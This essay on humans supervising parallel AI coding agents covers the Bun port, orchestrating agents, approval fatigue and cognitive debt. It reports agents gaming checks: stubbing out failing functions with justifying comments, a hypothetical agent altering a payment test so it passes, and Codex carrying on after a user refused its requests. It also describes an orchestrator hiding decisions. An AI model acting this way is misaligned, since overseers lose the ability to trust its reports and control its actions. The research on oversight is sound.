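The existing tests replaced much of the reading. They were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. On one operating system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks of Bun's behavior. Agents worked through the failures until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running.

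The tests were likely to catch an error (a high d in the earlier criterion for checking) and took very little of Sumner's own time, so extra work added much less review than usual. Before release, the loss if an error got through (L) was also low, because he could discard a failed translation and keep using the old program.

An agent translating Bun could look up how the new code should behave in the old code, whereas Ruth has to decide which customers can get a refund. The Rust compiler also helped by producing about 16,000 error messages, which the agents used as a list of things to fix.

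The reviewing agents looked for mistakes that the compiler allowed. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume the change was wrong. Once, they found code that would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner also compared much of the old and new code himself and checked whether the reviewers were catching real differences.

Sumner still counts 19 known cases where something that used to work broke, and the team has fixed them all. In one case, the agents had copied an instruction inside a sanity check. Zig runs such an instruction in every version of the program, but Rust drops it from the version that users get, so part of Bun's automatic page reloading failed for users but worked in the developers' version. Nineteen seems low for a program of this size, though it includes only the faults found by July.

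Few projects start with tests like Bun's, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its guide to such migrations. Anthropic advises users to have a reliable way of judging the result before they start, and to check that the tests pass on the original program and fail on a deliberately broken one.

It also describes a project without a ready-made set of tests. Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, translated an internal tool from Python into 165,000 lines of TypeScript. He had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic tasks on both versions and compared the results. Seven tasks leave a lot unchecked, so Claude designed a larger set of tests and ran them over four nights, fixing faults along the way.

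Both projects had a working original to compare against, but Ruth's refund button doesn't. She could ask for a test that checks whether the button refuses refunds on orders already shipped, but she would first have to remember that she wanted this limit. The Bun port is good evidence that one person can direct dozens of agents on work with a known right answer, but much weaker evidence for new features, where the user is still working out what the answer should be.

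### Letting an agent supervise the others

Ruth could have an orchestrating agent supervise the ten agents for her. It would run them as subagents, answer their questions and review their work. It could respond to a waiting agent within seconds, without needing three minutes to find the right window. This would remove much of the delay that lowered fan-out in the drone experiment.

However, somebody still has to check the work. Suppose ten agents each produce a result that takes 4 minutes to review. If Ruth only reads a 4-minute summary from the orchestrator, she has left it at least 36 of the 40 minutes of checking. If the orchestrator has misunderstood her, all ten agents may build on the same mistake. She may not notice this from the summary, because it can accurately state that the agents followed their instructions.

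She would also miss many of the decisions. At 9:10, the refund agent asked her whether refunds include the delivery charge. An orchestrator could have picked an answer and moved on, and Ruth might never have learned that there was a choice to make. She might also never learn of the instructions it writes to other agents, the objections it overrules and the attempts it abandons. Ruth could look for these in the sessions' records, but she would need a reason to.

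Olsen and Goodrich foresaw part of this problem in software that chooses which robot an operator should attend to next. The operator still has to understand the robot's situation, which may take longer if they don't know why the software picked that robot. The software may also pick badly. They compare it to a security system that shows a guard the cameras with the most movement, which in a windstorm would be the ones pointed at trees. An orchestrator that reports only what it rates as important could likewise fill Ruth's screen with harmless warnings and leave out the refund rule.

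The Bun port had a similar failure. When Sumner told agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Two agents were reviewing each batch of changes, but they apparently let some of this through. Because Sumner was still reading what the agents produced, he noticed that the ones writing the code were also adding suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. He added a rule telling the reviewers to reject such code, and the problem stopped within hours.

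Ruth could tell an orchestrator to pass on every question about what customers are allowed to do. That instruction would have brought her the question about the delivery charge, but not the one about whether customers can cancel shipped orders, because no agent asked it.

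## Losing track of goals across parallel sessions

People who run several sessions at once often forget things they knew when they started. At nine o'clock, Ruth knew which orders customers should be able to cancel. By half past nine, she was also thinking about a failing payment test and a date format.

### The task, the state and the purpose

Ruth can lose track of what she asked the agent to do in a session. At 9:26 she had to reread the invoice conversation before she could answer a simple question about dates. She can usually recover the task easily, because her instruction is still in the conversation.

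She can also lose track of a session's state, meaning what the agent has done so far and whether it is working, stuck or finished. At 9:15 she may have remembered what the invoice session was for, but she didn't know it had stopped. A better memory wouldn't have helped, because the session stopped while she was looking elsewhere.

The purpose is why Ruth started the work. Suppose she is replacing the invoice component because its maker will stop fixing security holes on Friday. The agent offers to improve the layout of the invoices as well, and she agrees. By Friday afternoon she has three layouts to choose from, but the shop still runs on the old component. She can accurately describe the session's task and state, but she has forgotten the deadline, and rereading the conversation won't remind her because she never typed it.

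### Interviews and a survey at Microsoft

The most direct evidence comes from *ParallelPilot* (2026), for which Long, Shi and colleagues at Microsoft Research interviewed 14 people from their own organisation in June 2026. Half were doctoral students on research internships, and the rest were software engineers, senior researchers and engineering managers. In hour-long interviews, the researchers invited participants to share their screens and walk through a real project.

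Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran two to four. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, although one also described handing small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. These numbers are close to Osmani's personal limit of three to four. But the invitation was for people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions, so it would have missed programmers who had settled on one or two.

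All 14 participants said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took extra work. One had concentrated on the details in one window and then couldn't remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Participants also commonly lost track of what state their sessions were in. They most reliably missed agents' errors and requests for clarification, which needed immediate attention. Ten had arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance, but they often missed updates if they looked away even briefly.

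The drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment were also slow to notice when drones needed attention. Two of Long and colleagues' participants linked noticing problems late to lost productivity, which is the mildest likely consequence. An agent that hits an error and tries to work around it might do damage before anyone checks on it.

In August, Long and colleagues surveyed 16 developers from the same company before testing a supervision tool with them. Most reported trouble with parallel sessions:

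| Difficulty | Developers reporting it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing why agents made their decisions | 15 |
| Mentally taxing switches between sessions | 14 |
| Overlapping or conflicting edits | 14 |
| Keeping track of concurrent sessions | 11 |
| Missing changes in an agent's status | 11 |
| Recalling what they had already accomplished | 11 |
| Knowing when to intervene | 10 |
| Splitting work into tasks | 8 |

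Fifteen of the 16 rated themselves as beginners or somewhat experienced at parallel coding, so some of this trouble may fade with practice. But it probably doesn't disappear, because ten of the 14 people interviewed had run parallel sessions more than 30 times and still described it.

Both samples are small and come from inside one company. The researchers were developing a tool for these problems, which gave them a reason to ask about trouble. Even if the 14 had been a random sample, up to about a fifth of similar developers could have no overhead at all, by the same rule of thumb as for faultless runs. Neither set of answers shows how often people lose track in a day or how it affects them. The evidence that people lose track of the purpose of their work is even weaker, because none of the difficulties in the table concerns it.

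Some of the trouble would also occur with a single agent. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 regular agent users at a large technology company, including engineers, designers and researchers. Eleven said they switched to other work while an agent ran, and seven looked at their phones or social media. They couldn't plan these breaks because they didn't know whether a run would take seconds or an hour. One participant reported missing the end of a run "all the time", even when watching for it. A second session is therefore one of several distractions during a run, though it also gets some work done.

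### Seeing, understanding and predicting

Researchers who study pilots and other operators use the term situation awareness for knowing what a system is doing, what that means for the goal and what it will do next. Endsley set out the standard theory in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), which treats these as three levels of awareness.

When the checkout session finished at 9:17, Ruth saw only the green marks and the agent's summary. She did not see that the payment test had been altered, so she had no way to recognise that it now passed with the fault still present, or to predict that some customers' payments would keep failing.

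Agents make this mistake easy because they supply an interpretation along with the facts. A pilot who reads a falling altitude has to work out what it means. Ruth was given the conclusion that the fault was gone, so she could feel that she understood the session without having seen the change behind it. The survey result on agents' decisions fits this account, since a user can know that an agent has finished without knowing why it chose one solution over another.

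The levels also depend on remembering the goal. Ruth can see that the invoice agent is working on a third layout, but she will recognise this as a problem only if she remembers Friday's deadline.

Endsley treats attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. These limits seem to apply to people running coding agents, because each session adds facts to hold in mind. But the paper presents a theoretical model, so Ruth can't use it to work out whether her limit is two sessions or five.

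### Memory for suspended goals

When Ruth leaves the refund session to answer the invoice agent, she has to remember what she was about to do. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that people have no special mental store for such intentions. A goal is an ordinary memory that competes with other memories, and the most active one directs what the person does next. They calculate a goal's activation, m, as

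m = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and T is the time since they formed it. The formula makes a goal stronger each time someone thinks of it and weaker as it ages.

Suppose Ruth spends three seconds fixing the refund goal in her mind. In the model she can retrieve it about ten times a second, so n is 30 and the goal's activation is ln(30 / √3), or about 2.9. If she doesn't think of it again, its activation five minutes after she began forming it is ln(30 / √300), or about 0.5. By then, an invoice goal that she formed in the same way one minute earlier has an activation of ln(30 / √60), or about 1.4. If she now asks herself what she was doing, she will probably think of the invoices.

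To recall an older goal, she needs a reminder, or cue. Altmann and Trafton argue that a good cue has to be in view both when she leaves the task and when she returns, and should be linked to few other goals. They tested the theory with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Players constantly have to set one move aside to make another possible, and the disks serve as cues. The researchers built a computer simulation of a player and compared it with existing data on how long people took and what errors they made.

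Agent sessions provide worse cues than the disks. A disk stays where the player left it, but an agent keeps adding text, so the line Ruth was reading when she left may have scrolled out of sight. Three similar terminal windows may each remind her of all three tasks. Unlike the puzzle's players, she has a written record. Rereading it takes time but lets her recover the task, though she can recover its purpose only if somebody wrote that down.

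Experiments on interruptions support the general idea. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people solving a similar puzzle, the Tower of London, and found that they took longer to retrieve a goal after a longer suspension or a more complex interruption. Reviewing another agent's code is long and complex, so Ruth should expect to be slow to retrieve her goal when she returns. The size of the delay in these puzzles can't be applied to her, however, because a Tower of Hanoi player may have to hold a goal for five or ten seconds, while Ruth might leave a session for an hour.

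In an experiment by Trafton, some participants got an eight-second warning before an interruption. They used the time to prepare and resumed the original task faster than participants who got no warning. Ruth can usually give herself those eight seconds, because a paused agent will wait. The participants without a warning also got faster at resuming with practice, which is another reason to expect experienced users to cope better than beginners.

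### Attention left on the previous task

Ruth can also have the opposite problem and keep thinking about a session after she has left it. Sophie Leroy named this "attention residue" in *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (2009), which reports two experiments. Jarrett's *The surprising benefits of time pressure at work* (2009) describes them in more detail.

In the first experiment, 84 students worked on a word task. Some got a version they could finish and others an impossible one. Half also heard that other people had struggled to finish in the five minutes available, which put them under time pressure. The students then decided quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Some of the words came from the earlier task, and students who recognised these especially fast were probably still thinking about it. Those who had finished under time pressure showed fewer signs of still thinking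 about the task than those who hadn't finished or who had finished without pressure.

The second experiment tested whether the residue affected performance on the next task. After a similar word task, 78 students assessed job applicants' CVs, and again those who had finished under time pressure did best. They were also the most confident that they had completed the first task. Leroy suggests that a sense of closure lets people turn their full attention to something new.

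Ruth gets very little closure, because she leaves something unfinished whenever she switches between running sessions. Even when an agent reports that it is done, the task stays open for her until she has reviewed the result, and she may still have doubts after that. If the finding applies to her work, she would do worse at whatever she turns to next. For example, thoughts of the invoice session would make her a worse reviewer of the refund code.

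Leroy and Glomb (2018), in *Tasks Interrupted*, found that people who expect to resume interrupted work under time pressure have more difficulty concentrating on the task that interrupted it. According to the University of Washington's *Task interrupted* (2018), one of their four studies surveyed 202 working professionals about their own interruptions, so the evidence doesn't come only from students in a laboratory.

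Nobody was working on the students' unfinished word task in these experiments, while Ruth's agent continues hers without her, and that difference could matter a lot. Handing the task over might free her mind, as handing a job to a reliable colleague can. Or it might occupy her mind more, because the agent could stop or go wrong at any moment. Pu and colleagues lean towards the second view, suggesting that users who leave a running agent have two things to monitor instead of one. The fact that 14 developers found switching taxing doesn't settle the question, because having to rebuild a forgotten task in memory is also tiring.

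### How cheap starts widen the work

Most of the work in Ruth's three sessions needed doing, but agents also make it easy for her to start work that doesn't. The people Long and colleagues interviewed typically opened another session because they were waiting for the first one. One didn't want to "wait sequentially for things to happen", and another was trying to stay busy and keep the agents busy too. A task that someone starts to fill the wait may not be the most important one on their list.

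These developers did, though, break large goals into manageable tasks before launching any sessions, and they commonly picked a main task to watch closely and secondary ones to check later. That should help them keep track of their main goal better than starting whatever comes to mind.

Work can also grow within a session. Ruth's agent offered new invoice layouts, and accepting took one word. Agents sometimes expand the work without asking, and this was a common reason for stepping in among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed. Programmers have long called it scope creep when a project keeps growing past its original aim. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly cites two programmers, Wes McKinney and Tim O'Brien, who think agents have made it much worse. Theirs is an informed opinion without measurements to support it.

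Heavy users' own accounts are anecdotes too, and they don't all support the same conclusion. In *How to Stop AI Agents From Frying Your Brain*, Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter about AI, says he keeps several agents running. Some search his archive for topics he has neglected, and others analyse what his best articles have in common. He has nearly 1,000 drafts that he will never revise and more open projects than he can remember. He writes that he leaves more tasks unfinished each week than he used to start before he had agents. He thinks agents have removed the effort of starting something but not of continuing it.

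Jozefiak (2026), in *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, is more positive about the results. For three or four months he used agents for almost everything, with 50 or more active threads on some days. He found this satisfying and got further than ever before, but the constant small decisions left him tired by the end of the week. Sometimes he doesn't give the first instruction because his agents pick up the context from what he is already doing, which saves him effort but also removes an occasion to state what the work is for.

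### Waste or exploration

A person can finish far more work than before even as unfinished projects pile up. Suppose a small project used to take Ruth eight hours to write and two hours to check and release, so she completed four in a 40-hour week. With agents, she needs only 15 minutes to start a project, but finishing it still takes her two hours. If she starts 40 projects in a week, that takes ten hours, and in the remaining 30 she finishes 15 and leaves 25 unfinished.

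She now has 25 unfinished projects, more than the four she used to start in a week. Romero's complaint would be literally true of her, but she has finished almost four times as much as before.

If Ruth had started only what she could finish, she would have completed 17 projects instead of 15. Finishing two fewer was worthwhile if starting 40 helped her choose a better 15. A writer who tries ten openings and keeps one hasn't wasted the other nine, and an abandoned rough version of a program can also be useful if it shows whether the idea works.

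The calculation assumes that the unfinished projects don't slow her down, but the research on memory and attention gives reason to doubt that. If they raised the time she needs to finish a project from two hours to three, she would complete only ten. She would finish fewer projects than before she had agents only if each one took more than seven and a half hours. So having too many projects open can substantially reduce someone's output even when she is much more productive than she used to be, and she wouldn't notice the loss by comparing herself with her old output.

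How projects ended is a better guide to wasted effort than how many are unfinished. Ruth has explored an idea if she looked at what the agent built, learned something and decided to drop it, but she learned nothing if she forgot the session was there. Some of Romero's abandoned drafts may be ideas he tried and rejected, but he also says that on some days he forgets half the things he is doing. No study appears to have counted how many projects heavy users finish, reject or forget, so the balance between waste and exploration is unknown.

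The harm from extra work also depends on what it displaces. Unlike an abandoned draft in a folder, which harms nobody, a half-finished feature in a live shop needs maintenance. On a quiet afternoon, three new invoice layouts might have been worth trying even if Ruth used none of them. In the week when security fixes for the old component end, working on the layouts could keep her from replacing it, which could harm the shop far more than the lost hours.

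## Approving agents' actions without reading them

Ruth approved a long command after reading only its first few words, and it deleted a shared folder of sample invoices. She could have read the rest in fifteen seconds, but she had answered many similar prompts before and none had mattered.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to approval prompts as their number grows. Even a well-rested user can click through prompts without reading them. Approval fatigue differs from turning on auto-approve, which is a deliberate decision not to check.

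### Why people stop reading prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve every action. Anthropic then began moving them to a classifier, a second model that judges each action. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic concedes that nobody could start a large task under the old default and walk away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of approval prompts per session. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these approval decisions, and one complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

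Almost all the requests are harmless, so a user who approves without reading nearly always gets the same result as one who reads, and gets it sooner. Each time this happens, reading seems a little less necessary. Even a bad approval may not correct the habit. Ruth will learn about the loss of the sample invoices only when somebody needs one, and by then she may not connect it with a prompt she answered days earlier.

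Many prompts are also hard to understand. Zhong and colleagues show one from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user asked it to replace a word in a file. The prompt displayed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for both the old and the new one. It also included an option to stop being asked about the replacement command in future. Prompts for short commands can be even less informative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show. Even a user who reads the prompt carefully has almost no chance of catching an error without opening the file.

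The session waits while the user reads each approval prompt. Reading 300 prompts for 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours, while glancing at each for three seconds takes 15 minutes. One participant in the interviews admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Refusing can take even longer, because the agent needs another way to do the job and the user then has to judge that too. After another participant refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on. He could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set.

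Researchers found similar behaviour long before agents existed. Felt and colleagues (2012, summarised by Salerno and colleagues) reported that Android users paid limited attention to permission screens and had limited understanding of them. Vance and colleagues (2018) studied security warnings using brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments, and found that people paid less attention as the warnings recurred. Some of the same researchers had earlier reported that people get less used to warnings whose appearance keeps changing. Agent prompts usually look alike, so users probably get used to them quickly.

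Agents' approval prompts also take more effort to judge than a phone's permission screen. Phone apps request access to something familiar, such as the camera. When an agent requests permission to run a command it has just written, the user has to work out both what the command does and whether the task requires it.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. In both, Anthropic argues that people have stopped paying close attention to the prompts and that its classifier should make most of the decisions instead.

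Neither approval rate shows by itself that users approve requests without reading them. If 97 of every 100 requests are sound, a user who studies every request and judges it correctly will approve 97% of them, only three points fewer than a user who approves everything unread. The higher rate also doesn't show that users' attention fell between the two measurements, since the agents may have made fewer bad requests.

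Anthropic makes a better argument by comparing how often users reject plans and single actions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of requests for single actions, so they are clearly willing to say no. But a plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a different approach. The comparison makes it likely that people read plans, but it doesn't show how many of the approved commands they should have refused.

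The 97% also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with all permission checks off.

### One harmful request among five, and among 300

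The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of falling attention. Suppose Ruth gets exactly one harmful request in a session, and it is equally likely to come at any point. She has a 90% chance of catching it if it is among the first 10 requests, 60% if it is among the next 40, and 20% after that. She approves every harmless request.

If the session has five requests, she has a 90% chance of catching the harmful one. If it has 300, her chance is the average over all positions:

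(10 × 90% + 40 × 60% + 250 × 20%) / 300 ≈ 28%

| | 5 requests | 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching the harmful request, attention falls | 90% | 28% |
| Chance of catching it, attention stays at 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Average approval rate, attention falls | 82% | 99.9% |
| Average approval rate, attention stays at 90% | 82% | 99.7% |
| Time to read every request for 30 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 hours |

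Both sessions contain one harmful request, but the 295 extra harmless requests in the longer session raise Ruth's chance of approving it from 10% to 72%. Her overall approval rate would hardly show this, because it differs by only 0.2 percentage points from that of someone who stays alert through all 300 requests.

### A dangerous command planted among the prompts

Measuring attention directly requires inserting a request that a careful reader would refuse. Anthropic commissioned such an experiment through a research company, with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

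Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If we replace Ruth's invented rates with these, using 17% for each of the first 50 prompts, she would catch a harmful request 17% of the time among five prompts and 7% of the time among 300. So the testers missed most dangerous commands even before repetition could have worn them down much, and approval fatigue then made their checking worse.

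Real users may do better than the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study, had no code of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing bad could happen. Repetition may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and if hasty testers tended to reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, their haste explains some of the difference. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing prompts with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

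Even so, a rate of 13.6% is far from reassuring. Salerno and colleagues also mention an experiment by Yan (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority.

The results apply to the earlier example of a command that alters the customer database, where a five-minute check cost Ruth $5 and reduced an expected loss of $100 by $70. A three-second glance costs about 5 cents. If it catches only 5% of errors, it saves $5, far more than it costs. But it leaves $95 of the expected loss, and once Ruth has clicked to approve, she may believe she has checked the command.

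### What developers report about their habits

Wu and colleagues asked the 203 developers in their survey how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type. The shares for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 who thoroughly reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other risky types of action without close review. But most of the links the researchers tested between how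 people reviewed code and how they approved actions were not statistically significant.

Knowing about incidents didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. Careless approval might also lead to incidents that the developers then learn about.

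For six of the seven types of action, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

These figures show how common the habit is, but not how often it leads to mistakes. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is sensible, and the survey didn't ask whether the unreviewed requests were like that. It also didn't ask which actions people had allowed in advance, and two developers with the same habits may see very different prompts depending on what they've allowed. The 21% who often don't look closely before letting an agent read sensitive files are therefore more worrying than the 64% overall.

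The sample has problems beyond its reliance on volunteers. To exclude bots and careless answers, the researchers removed 251 responses that were completed too quickly, all from people recruited through social media and referrals. This removed two thirds of that group's responses that had passed earlier checks, probably including some from honest people who answered quickly. The main results pointed in the same direction among participants from the paid platform, which is somewhat reassuring. But in the social media and referral group, some of the estimates behind the finding about incidents were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

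After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher because few people like to admit it. They recruited respondents through professional contacts and online forums, where people with strong views on agents may be more likely to respond.

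Of these practitioners, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in an isolated environment where it could do little damage. These habits roughly fit the criterion for checking, because they direct effort to the most harmful errors.

The weak point is that users have to notice which kind of request they are looking at. Of the practitioners, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Someone who means that can still give access by approving a command without noticing that its last part opens a file of passwords. Ruth would have refused to delete the sample invoices if anyone had asked her plainly.

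### How supervision goes with strain

Approval prompts are one of several demands on people who supervise agents. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed reported a lighter workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. The activities included monitoring agents while doing other work and handling approval requests and other interruptions.

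The developers who found monitoring agents alongside other tasks more demanding were more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying (a correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They were also more likely to say that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working (0.37). Those who found approval requests and interruptions demanding were somewhat more likely to say that they accepted code they didn't fully understand (0.22).

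These relationships are modest, and a survey taken at one moment can't show what causes what. Demanding supervision may make people unhappy with their jobs, or already unhappy people may find supervision more demanding. If general unhappiness explained the results, people who found supervision more demanding should also have reported enjoying coding less, but the demands had very little connection with enjoyment. About a quarter of respondents said that agents made coding more enjoyable but reduced their satisfaction with the work.

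People who find approval prompts exhausting may answer them faster, which makes each prompt less tiring but also less useful. Attention may also fall as requests accumulate. Wu and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for future research because they did not record how many prompts each developer received.

### Less oversight or a different kind

Users may stop reading prompts because they have found a better way to supervise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from records of Claude Code use. New users used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one instruction from the user and the agent's work on it.

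In Anthropic's interpretation, beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they supervised this way, watching the agent's output and intervening when necessary.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The share of turns they interrupt rises from 5% to 9%, which is almost double but still leaves 91% uninterrupted. Longer turns could account for part of the rise, since they offer more opportunities to interrupt. If experienced users' turns lasted twice as long, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per hour of agent work than the earlier 5%. Experienced users may also give agents harder tasks, which need more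 correction.

Experienced users may also have trusted the product more from the beginning, since anyone who reaches 750 sessions has liked it enough to keep using it. If so, some of the difference between them and beginners would reflect who stayed rather than how people change.

Interrupting an agent can't replace approval prompts for every kind of error. It works well when the agent has misunderstood the task, because the user can see the work going wrong and redirect it. This is also the most common reason developers give for stepping in. But a deletion may take less than a second, so even a user who is watching closely will see it only afterward. An experienced user with auto-approve on could therefore become better at catching misunderstandings while becoming worse at preventing irreversible damage.

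The survey gives little sign that people make up for this in other ways. Developers who granted agents more autonomy did not use significantly more safeguards, such as limits on what the agent could access, and in most comparisons they were more likely to approve actions without close review. Wu and colleagues did not test whether these developers watched their agents more closely, so Anthropic could still be right that attention has moved. Neither Anthropic's records nor the survey can show whether experienced users catch more or fewer harmful actions than beginners, because neither counts the ones people missed.

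### Whether users hold agents back

Anthropic also argues that people give agents less autonomy than the models could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the only cause. Users seem to have discovered that the models they already had could do more.

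That is a fair inference, but it doesn't establish how much more autonomy would be wise. The Decoder reports that experienced users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and steady product improvements could all have contributed to the longer runs. Trust can grow faster than an agent's reliability, in which case longer runs show only that users have become more willing to wait before checking.

Anthropic's other evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. This isn't directly comparable with the 45 minutes, which is how long the agent ran. An agent might do five hours of human work in that time. The estimate also refers to tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. That may be fine for an experiment Ruth can throw away, but she wouldn't let an agent with a 50% success rate change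 the refund system unsupervised.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and earns more when people use it more, so it benefits if customers decide they are too cautious. It also has far better records of what users do than any outside researcher, so its counts are more trustworthy than its advice. Anthropic does concede that handing approvals to its classifier, as it advises, is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully.

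### Approvals in reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues looked for the consequences of poor review in 290 public reports about agents misusing access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. Most come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 of the 290 reports, somebody suffered harm. The others demonstrate an attack or describe a flaw that could lead to harm.

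The researchers counted the user's review of the agent's actions as a factor in 105 reports, or 36%. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had gone through automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed choice. A report could fall under both. Model failures contributed to 168 reports and failures of the agent program's protections to 218, so poor review was seldom the only cause.

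The 80 reports involving auto-approve make up 28% of the total, but they don't show that it is especially dangerous. A quarter of Claude Code sessions now begin with permission checks off, so auto-approve could account for a similar share of accidents even if prompts prevented nothing. That comparison is rough, because the reports involve other products and earlier dates, and some may omit the user's settings. The reports also can't show how many accidents the prompts prevented, since a user who refuses a bad command has no accident to report.

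The reports are more informative about what reading could have achieved. In the 31 with an uninformative prompt, a more careful user might have read the command for a full minute and still approved it. Reading might have helped Ruth, because the command on her screen named the invoice folder.

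## Accepting work one does not understand

Ruth opened a pull request with 640 changed lines after reading two of its 14 files. If she had read the other 12, she would know what the new code does, but she might still not know why the agent wrote it that way. She will need to understand its reasons when the shop changes its refund policy.

Accepting work without understanding it isn't always overreliance, because the work may be correct. The lack of understanding may cause problems only when somebody has to change the work.

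### Why checking can take longer than producing

A programmer who writes code by hand learns things such as which simpler solution failed and why one odd-looking line has to stay. A reviewer has to infer these things from the finished code. To review the refund change properly, Ruth would have to work out which orders can reach the new code, what happens if the bank rejects a refund halfway through, and whether another part of the shop relied on lines the agent removed. She would also have to notice what is missing from the diff, such as the limit on shipped orders that nobody wrote.

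Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about their work with agents. One compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent a long time trying to change something as small as a font size, because the code was "a lot harder to understand because I didn't write it".

A reviewer can ask an agent why it wrote something, as they would ask a colleague, but one participant estimated that about 10% of the agent's explanations were wrong and said they always sounded very confident.

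Corrections make the review longer still. Participants felt they had to go through the whole change again after each one, since the agent might have altered other parts. Suppose an agent writes a feature in 12 minutes and Ruth reviews it in 40. She asks for two corrections, which take the agent 4 minutes each, and each repeat review takes her 20. Ruth has then been reviewing for 80 minutes to check 20 minutes of the agent's work. She could read only the lines that changed since the last version, but she would be assuming that the rest still works with them.

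Checking can also be far quicker than producing. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check, because anyone can compare the finished grid with the rules without knowing how the solver filled it in. Bun's tests let Sumner check his translation in a similar way. Ruth has no such check for the refund button, so she has to understand the code to judge it.

### Sound code that nobody can explain

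Cognitive debt is the gap between what a system contains and what the people responsible for it understand. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies the term to teams, whose shared understanding of a system wears away over time. The older term, technical debt, refers to shortcuts in the code that make it harder to change later. If a programmer copies the same price calculation into five places, anyone who reads the code can find that debt. Cognitive debt depends on what people know, so the same code can leave one team with a lot of it and another with none.

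Suppose an agent writes the code that works out delivery charges for Ruth's shop. The code is tidy, correct and covered by tests. One line rounds the weight up to the next half kilogram, but only for parcels to islands. The agent took this rule from the courier's price list, and nobody at the shop knows the rule exists. A year later, a colleague who is simplifying the code removes the line, and a test fails. The colleague can't tell whether the test or the change is wrong. Although the code has no technical debt, the colleague has to either spend an afternoon researching a one-line edit or guess.

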